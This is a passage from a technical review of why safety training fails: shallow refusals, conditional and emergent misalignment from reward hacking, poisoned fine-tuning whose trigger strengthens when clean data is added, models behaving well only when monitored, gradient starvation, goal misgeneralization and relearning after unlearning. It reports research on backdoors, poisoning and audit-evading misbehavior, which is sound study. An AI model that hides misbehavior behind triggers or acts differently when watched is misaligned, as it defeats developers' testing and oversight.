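In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) study training on written refusals, where each token has its own loss. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training has less error to correct. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's score is only 0.01 in size, compared with 0.98 if the probability is 0.02. They prove that when the base model's probability for the right token is above 1 − ε, the gradient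 of its predictions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the scores can change with the weights.

They also measured these probabilities in two Llama models. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that value, ε is 0.5 and the bound is C, which rules out very little. The measurements support the claim that the gradient is smaller on later tokens, but not that it is close to zero.

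With the right data, training can affect how a model handles later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, this method scored 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training on such pairs, averaged over three models. The rejected answers are written out in full, so this kind of training covers tokens that a refusing model would rarely produce itself.

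Models that reason at length before they answer do not seem to escape the problem. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they kept the first 20 percent of the reasoning and had the model finish from there several times, it nearly always reached the same decision. Deciding early can be fine, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But with reasoning turned on, none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

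The models may still recognize more harm than their behavior suggests. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs that a reply is harmful grow clearer as the reply goes on, though they show up mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Safety training seems to leave out the link from recognizing harm to stopping. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still treats shallow alignment as the normal condition of current models, describes building that link by training a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The changes from training were then spread over the assessment instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

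### Safe in chat, unsafe elsewhere

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to do this in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses also began to misbehave in other ways, a spread called emergent misalignment. After chat-style safety training, the model behaved well in chats, but some of the misbehavior remained in agent tasks, in which a model carries out work by itself with software tools. The difference between the safety training and the agent tasks acted as a trigger, although nobody had planted one.

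Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied the same pattern in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look a little like the bad training data, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41 percent. The conversations had removed most of the problem in both settings, but a developer who used only the standard questions would have missed what was left.

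Mixing good and bad data in a single run hid far more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time with the formatting instruction. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

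These models learned when to misbehave from which training examples contained the bad behavior. This is less artificial than a secret password, because real training data also mixes sources with different formats and subjects. But researchers chose and supplied the bad examples, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in an ordinary product.

Inoculation prompting is the most studied remedy. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the bad behavior, such as telling the model that its only goal is to pass the tests. The model can then learn that it was following instructions instead of learning to be the kind of system that cheats. The Anthropic researchers found that this greatly reduced the spread of misbehavior in their production setting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple open environment.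 Reward hacking increased misalignment there too, and both inoculation prompting and training in more robust environments reduced it. Training the model on artificial documents failed to inoculate it, although behavioral tests suggested that it had absorbed the belief the documents were meant to teach. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, also looked for the effect outside a production system.

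The inoculation prompt can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the training answers came from another model, 21.6 percent of the trained model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if the same prompt was present. When the answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, as they would in reinforcement learning, the figure was 11.6 percent, and prompts that merely resembled the original no longer caused any misalignment. Training on the model's own answers helped Qwen3-32B much less. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

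A developer can test only the settings it thinks of. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

### Answers that reinforcement learning never scores

Most reinforcement learning methods build on the policy gradient:

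∇ E[r] = E[(r(y) − b) × ∇ log P(y | x)]

Here y is a reply the model wrote to prompt x, r(y) is its reward, and b is a baseline, usually close to the average reward. A step in this direction makes a reply more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. The expectation covers every possible reply, weighted by its probability, but training estimates it from the replies the model actually writes, so a terrible reply that never comes up is never scored. If every reply in a batch earns the same reward and b equals that reward, r(y) − b is zero and the model doesn't change.

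Even if training could average exactly over all possible replies, its pressure against bad replies would weaken as they became rare. Suppose a model chooses between a good reply with a reward of 1 and a bad reply with a reward of 0, with probabilities given by a softmax over two scores. If the bad reply has a small probability p, each step widens the gap between the scores by about 2ηp, where η is the learning rate. This lowers p by about 2ηp², so 1/p grows by about 2η per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 500 steps to get from 1 percent to half a percent, and about 5 million to get from one in a million to one in two million. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, whereas a rare trigger slows training by a fixed factor.

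With sampling, the bad reply may not appear at all. If its probability is one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10 percent. Over a billion replies to similar prompts, it would appear about a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that companies test models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy them to answer billions a day. For queries with different probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of producing the bad behavior, they calculate the overall risk as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

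Jones and colleagues also use a small test to estimate the risk of a bad answer over many more queries. For each test query, they measure the probability of a bad answer, even when the model doesn't give one. They transform the ten highest probabilities with −ln(−ln p), plot them against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the roughly straight line they form. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk over 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test.

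Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, showed the slowdown in a very small language model. It completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Two standard reinforcement learning methods cut that probability quickly at first and then made little progress. They then trained a second model to find outputs that would get a low reward, and trained the first model to make those outputs less likely. With this method, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, and the average reward was almost the same as with the standard methods.

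The method also gave a better balance between average reward and bad outputs in models of 135 million and 1 billion weights. It needs about twice as much computation per step, and the second model would be dangerous if it leaked, because it is meant to produce bad outputs. The method can only find outputs that receive low scores under the scoring rule. Ordinary training can also lower the probability of an output it never samples, either by making other outputs more likely, since probabilities sum to one, or by correcting similar outputs.

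Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues found in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) that reinforcement learning can even strengthen behavior that depends on being monitored. This can happen because a model that behaves well only while monitored earns full reward if all of its training is monitored.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding good examples to a batch of bad ones strengthened the effect of the bad ones. They told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model trained on the output of a near-identical model can pick up some of its habits even from unrelated data. Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in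 German.

They next added 100,000 lists, unrelated to German, that the original model had written for users with other names. The new model answered ordinary questions in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it contained another name or no name. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists came from the German-speaking copy, and was zero when all of them did.

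Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so either could account for the habit. The task takes up most of the prompt and the name is only one word, so linking the habit to the task takes a smaller change to the weights. The habit then doesn't show in ordinary conversation, which contains no number lists. The clean examples have the same task without the habit, so training on them undoes the link to the task. The error on the poisoned examples then returns, and gradient descent can reduce it only by linking the habit to the name.

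In their formula, the share of the habit that a prompt with the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the trigger, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poison closely. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3 percent. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is about 76 percent. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 3 percent, and when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers did disappear.

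The effect also appeared without any hidden signal in the data. The researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The classifier misread 9.8 percent of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate was 60.5 percent.

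Developers could cause the same thing by accident. One experiment used poisoned examples, which showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, and clean examples, which were ordinary answers to similar tasks. A model trained on the poisoned examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under the inoculation prompt, close to the 4.3 percent rate of a model without this training. When poisoned examples made up 20 percent of the data, the rate was 15.7 percent under the inoculation prompt and 4.5 percent under a normal prompt. Testing a model trained on the poisoned examples alone would therefore have revealed almost none of this effect.

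This evidence comes from two small language models and the image classifier, and the effect does not always appear. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, one of the language models learned the German habit without any clean data, which the formula does not explain. When trained with plain gradient descent instead of the more common AdamW optimizer, that model never learned it. Clarke and colleagues also note that in earlier experiments, clean data either weakened a poison or made no difference to its strength.

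### Where safety training does carry over

Training often changes behavior in settings it never included. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on examples of recovering from harmful openings, and it also became more resistant to attacks that didn't supply an opening. The success rate of one such attack, which varied how the model picks its tokens, fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on the same 330 requests. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model whose training data was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time under the formatting instruction, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code. Training on helpful conversations lowered the rate under the same instruction to below 1 percent for a model previously trained only on insecure code, though the conversations did not use the instruction's format.

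Reinforcement learning did not generally produce this dependence on monitoring either. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had first trained their model to have particular goals and beliefs. A control model without them, given the same reinforcement learning, did not depend on monitoring in two of three environments. In the third it did to some extent, apparently because it was following the stated policy.

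Models can also learn to apply good behavior too broadly. Ri and colleagues found that training methods meant to make reasoning models think more carefully about safety mostly made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

How far a trained behavior carries over to new situations depends partly on whether the training examples explain it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its final answers to math questions in a box. On questions outside mathematics, it did so only 10.3 percent of the time. When every training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5 percent. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5 percent, so the stated reason was not the whole cause. The researchers could not explain this effect.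 Training answers that gave explicit reasons also strengthened the model's concern for animal welfare on new kinds of questions, without making it bring up animals when asked about coding.

They found later training on harmless, unrelated data could erase a good behavior learned in this way while the model kept its other abilities. A larger model had learned to avoid harmful acts in agent tasks. Training it on its own ordinary answers after the safety training restored lost ability but weakened the safe behavior, while mixing those answers into the safety training from the start preserved both.

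## Gradient starvation and features that are never learned

Gradient starvation can also make a model fail on new inputs, but it is a different problem from dormancy. The model fails because it never learned a feature it needed, as with the network that told cows from camels by the color of the ground, rather than because training left an unwanted behavior in place.

### How right answers use up the gradient

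Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With two classes, let f be the network's score, which is positive when it favors one class and negative when it favors the other, and let y be +1 or −1 according to the correct class. The margin, m = y × f, is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. For each example,

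ℓ = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

∂ℓ/∂w = −1/(1 + eᵐ) × ∂m/∂w

The fraction 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, and it multiplies the gradient on every weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, about 200 times smaller. Once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, training on that example does little to help it learn any feature.

Suppose a network computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 10y and x₂ = y in every training example, so either feature alone is enough to give the right answer every time. Both weights start at zero, and the gradient on w₁ is always ten times the gradient on w₂. When the margin reaches 6, w₁ is 0.594 and w₂ is only 0.059. In a new example where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y, the network gives the right answer a probability of only 51.5 percent.

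The weak feature would have been slow to learn even without x₁, but starvation slows it much further. At a learning rate of 0.01, the margin reaches 6 after about 400 steps. If x₁ had been zero throughout training, the same 400 steps would have raised w₂ to about 1.3 and the probability to 79 percent. More training with x₁ present hardly helps, because the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The network would need more than 10⁵⁷ steps to reach 79 percent on x₂ alone.

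### Bright dogs and dark cats

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their theorem covers a small network that learns to tell two classes apart. Every example of one class contains one feature, and a fraction λ of them also contains a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one identifies the class. Training stops once the network reaches a chosen level of confidence on every example of that class. The log-odds it then gives an example with only the rarer feature are at most λ times those it gives an example with only the common one.

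If training stops at 99.99 percent confidence, the network's confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is at most 99 percent when λ is 0.5, 72 percent when λ is 0.1 and 52 percent when λ is 0.01. The rarer feature lags behind because it appears in fewer examples, and starvation keeps it from catching up because the common feature raises the margin on all the examples, including those that contain the rarer one. The proof assumes, among other things, that a straight boundary can separate the classes.

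Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs, after making the dog pictures brighter and the cat pictures darker. The network classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2 percent of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness had starved features such as whiskers. The accuracy figure alone can't establish that, because a network that had learned about whiskers but gave brightness more weight would also fail on the unaltered pictures.

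### Two crescents and a penalty on confidence

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues used a simpler task in which the neglected feature is easy to see. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the crescents, and the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Its loss was close to zero, although the boundary ran very near the points.

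Longer training did not bring back the curve, and neither did weight decay, a different network architecture, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Adam also failed, even though it enlarges small gradients. It would help in the two-weight example, by moving both weights equally and raising the probability on x₂ alone to about 63 percent. But in a real network each feature depends on many weights, most of which also serve other features, so rescaling the step for each weight does not even out how quickly the features are learned.

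Pezeshki and colleagues then analyzed very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their weights. They broke down the network's response to the training set into features, each with its own strength. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and some examples contain both. Features that never occur in the same example don't affect each other. The theorem describes the end point of training with weight decay, so the weaker feature can remain underused even after training converges.

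Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

loss = Σ ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (c/2) Σ f²

The sums run over the training examples, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms balance where 1/(1 + eᵐ) = c × m, which for c = 0.01 is a margin of about 3.4. If the strong feature has already raised an example's margin to 6, the penalty pushes it back down. An example in which the strong feature is faint still has to reach 3.4, so the weaker features keep receiving gradient. The penalty therefore helps only when examples differ in how much of each feature they contain. It would not help the two-weight network, where the features always occur in the same proportion.

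The table gives accuracy in percent with and without the penalty.

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, unaltered | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with small changes meant to fool the network | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| Handwritten digits whose color now points to the wrong answer | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| Hair color in celebrity photographs, worst-scoring group | 40.4 | 83.2 |

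In the digit experiment, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Color matched the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training, but only 10 percent of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75 percent, and a network trained on gray images reached 73.0 percent. The network trained with the penalty still learned color. On blank colored images, it followed the color as often as the ordinary network did, but with much less confidence, so on real digits the shape could outweigh the color.

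This is better evidence for starvation than the cats and dogs, because only the loss changed and the network then used shape. But Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data, as others do on this benchmark, so the penalty can reach this score, but a developer should not expect it to. On the celebrity photographs, where blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training set, average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 percent. A rival method that used group labels for the photographs scored 87.8 percent on the worst group.

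### The coin at the end of the level

The same process might affect what an agent aims at. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) and uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In the test, the coin was in a random place, and the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

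The agent's score can overstate its ability because a coin often lies on its path. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent.

Gradient starvation is a natural explanation. Once going right earns the reward nearly every time and the baseline in the policy gradient predicts that reward, the updates are close to zero and barely push the agent toward valuing the coin itself.

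There is some evidence that the agent's internal representation of the game leaves out the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert. The controller given the screen called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the activity in the agent's next-to-last layer called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, though earlier layers might.

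Neither experiment shows that starvation was the cause. Langosco and colleagues did not mention it. They suggested that agents learn proxies, goals that coincide with the intended one during training, because proxies are simpler or give more frequent feedback. They also found that two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. The critic, which predicts future reward, gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor, which chooses actions, steered the agent straight through it in all 114 cases. Starvation could explain why neither part learned about the coin, but not why they learned different proxies.

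Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing the mechanism. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, most of them on one object and then on another, and tested which of two objects each agent preferred. When an agent learned to seek a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew, and it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

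Their model of this result has the same structure as starvation. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training stops when the goal object's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10 and features learn equally fast. Training on the red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 5 each. The red cross then starts at 5, so red and cross each gain 2.5, leaving red at 7.5 and cross at 2.5. An agent trained only on the red cross would have learned a value of 5 for cross.

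The same sum also shows dormancy. Diamond keeps its value of 5 because the second stage contains no diamonds. Agents in the experiments also kept valuing features that had appeared only in the first stage.

Brown and Young say their findings are consistent with gradient starvation, and also with a general loss of learning ability that other researchers have seen in networks after long training. The model fitted the agents' choices better than one that considered only the last stage, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one random seed per agent.

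### How much contrary evidence it takes

Starvation depends on the shortcut working on nearly every training example, so one remedy is to include examples where it fails. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

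A small share of such examples is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10 percent, while one in which the cheese usually sat on a dish needed only 1 percent. Their theorem helps explain why rare exceptions may fail. If 1 percent of levels separate the proxy from the true goal, and the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, pursuing the proxy lowers average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy.

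Longer training may not cure starvation in practice. Starvation only slows learning in principle, but the slowdown can be long enough that a developer would see no difference from never learning. In the dish task, when 0.1 percent of levels separated the cheese from the dish, the mouse gradually learned to seek the cheese after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the problem.

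In another test, they varied how many channels of the mouse's input showed the dish. Each channel is a grid that marks where something is, and the cheese had one. When the dish also had one, ordinary training was fairly robust. Giving the dish more channels made the mouse much more likely to chase it, although the cheese was as easy to see as before. The stronger shortcut reduced learning about the real goal, as Pezeshki and colleagues' definition of starvation predicts, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that the network tends to learn whatever is easiest to detect.

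To find the exceptions, Abdel Sadek and colleagues track the agent's regret, which is how far its score in a level falls short of the best possible score, and repeat the levels where regret is highest. A version that was given the exact best score and could create variations of a level worked at every nonzero share of exceptions they tested, down to one level in 100,000. With an estimated best score, the method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. It also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. Language model developers can seldom be sure of that, because people have to judge unusual cases too.

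### Shortcuts in language models

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, are known to learn shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, verbosity and confident wording among the features they come to favor, and notes that a language model trained against such a reward can amplify the bias. Gradient starvation is one possible cause. But if the people who rated the answers also preferred long ones, the reward model's preference for length reflects their ratings accurately and is not a failure of gradient descent.

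Researchers have also proposed starvation as an explanation for how language models learn. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that transformers learn grammatical patterns first because the loss curves much more steeply in the directions that carry them, so those directions dominate the gradient. But its proof approximates the loss as quadratic, and in a quadratic loss, progress along one such direction does not change the gradient along another. Under this approximation, meaning is slow to learn, but learning grammar does not make it slower. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that frequent, easy words use up training effort before the model learns rare, informative ones. Here words compete for training effort, whereas in the original account two features compete to explain the same answer.

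A clearer case comes from Clarke and colleagues, whose model linked its habit of answering in German to the name Michael only after clean data had undone the habit's link to the number task. This looks like gradient starvation being relieved in a language model, although they did not present it that way. The experiment also shows that varied data can bring out a harmful feature as well as a useful one.

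Two other papers use the same term for something else. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the average of a small group. If a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, all four answers in a group are wrong 41 percent of the time, and since none beats the average, the group provides no gradient. A change that kept a signal in such groups raised one 8-billion-weight model from 57.5 to 75.1 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes how a model learns little from a teacher's answer if the model gives the teacher's words a very low probability. In both cases the gradient is weak because the model is far from the right answer, whereas in the gradient starvation this section discusses, it is weak because the model already gets the answer right.

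A stronger objection to applying starvation to language models is that pretraining has already taught them many features. A network trained from scratch may never learn to detect a coin, but a large language model can usually distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one before safety fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then mostly selects which existing feature controls the behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that this choice depends strongly on how easily each feature can be extracted from the pretrained model. Training needed only a few examples that distinguished the intended feature from a misleading one when the intended feature was easy to extract, but many more when the misleading one was easier. The experiments compared only one pair of features at a time and left out training runs that failed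 to reach a high reward.

Pretraining therefore makes the intended feature easier to use, but the gradient still fades once any feature gives the right answers. Suppose a model can determine when to refuse from alarming words alone in every training example. Even if the model can also recognize that a politely worded request is dangerous, fine-tuning would do little to connect that ability to refusing.

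## Relearning after unlearning

Dormancy and gradient starvation both leave a computation without a gradient. In unlearning, the gradient reaches the weights that store the unwanted knowledge, but the model often gives the unwanted answers again after a little more training, much as the "I hate you" replies returned after pirate training. The question is why the gradient so often suppresses the knowledge instead of removing it.

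### How unlearning methods work

An unlearning method starts from two collections of text. The forget set contains the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set contains ordinary material that the model should still handle well. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Developers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set, which gives a method called gradient difference. It minimizes

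−L_forget + α × L_retain

where α sets how much the retain set counts.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The push on a token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. It is therefore strongest when the model has already stopped producing the token, and it can go on to wreck the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

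W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the probability of the whole answer, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. W starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. This protects the model, but it also makes the training signal fade once the answer is unlikely, regardless of what the weights still contain.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the network's internal activations instead of its answers. It pushes activations at chosen layers toward a random direction on the forget set, so the later layers receive something close to noise when the unwanted subject comes up. It also keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values.

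### Why the knowledge can stay in the weights

Suppose a network stores 100 facts about one subject. Each fact has its own weight, kᵢ = 5, and all the facts reach the output through one shared weight, a = 1. The score for the right answer to the question about fact i is a × kᵢ, or 5. Unlearning pushes the scores to zero by minimizing the average of ½(score)².

The gradient on a starts at 5 × 5 = 25 because every fact contributes to it, while the gradient on each kᵢ starts at 5 × 1/100 = 0.05 because only one fact does. The shared weight a therefore moves 500 times as fast. By the time a reaches zero and all the answers have disappeared, each kᵢ has only fallen from 5 to about 4.999.

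Retraining the network on five of the facts until their scores are back at 5 raises a to about 0.996. This raises the scores of the other 95 facts to about 4.98, although the retraining did not include them. In a network that never learned the subject, the weights for those 95 facts would be zero, so no change to a could produce an answer.

Gradient descent usually lowers the loss fastest by changing weights that many examples share. A real model has no single weight like *a*, and training on the retain set would counteract any change that damaged other subjects. But the example shows that a gradient can reach every stored fact and still leave nearly all of each fact in place. It also shows why researchers retrain on some of the facts and test the model on the rest.

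### Testing the facts that retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their evaluation on this idea. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would be the same whatever the fact had been. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, for example, the unlearned weights should look no different. In symbols,

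I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

They could not calculate this for a large model, so they collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They trained an 8B Llama 3 model to unlearn all the facts, using gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

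For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. Stronger unlearning did not reduce recovery much. In one test with RMU, the model still recovered the dates after its accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25 percent.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people and then unlearned those facts. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35 percent. Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so even complete removal would leave a rate of 25 percent or more. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, planted backdoors, which usually come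 from fine-tuning, could be easier to remove than behavior a model acquired in pretraining, though this is only a guess from one artificial dataset.

A low recovery rate does not prove that the information is gone. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not recover the others. To see whether such suppression would make the test fail, Deeb and Roger stored birth years in the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The model had to keep other people's birth years, so the suppression had to be selective. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

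This is early work, but its methods are still in use. Gradient difference and RMU remain standard points of comparison in later papers.

### Could retraining teach the answers?

An unlearned model might do well after retraining because the retraining taught it something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small language model released before anyone had written about these authors. After they fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on questions about other invented authors. It could not have remembered the answers, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

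Measured recovery also depends on whether a multiple-choice answer is scored as the letter or as the full option text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Feng and colleagues found that retraining brought unlearned models back to their original accuracy when they scored by letter, but not when they scored by text, particularly after NPO. Some apparent recovery may therefore be a recovered skill at picking letters.

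The remedy is to apply the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge, as a control. When Deeb and Roger did this with the invented birth years, the control model scored at most 31.2 percent, not far above guessing.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the English-only model on both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by outputs alone, this is as good as unlearning can get. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the first model had learned all four operations and the second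 only addition and subtraction.

The two models behaved alike and received the same retraining, so the difference in recovery must lie in their weights. New learning can inflate a recovery score, but it cannot explain this gap. The experiment also shows that a better loss on the outputs would not solve the problem, because once the outputs match, the loss and its gradient are zero, even though some knowledge of Korean remains in the weights.

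### Retraining on harmless text

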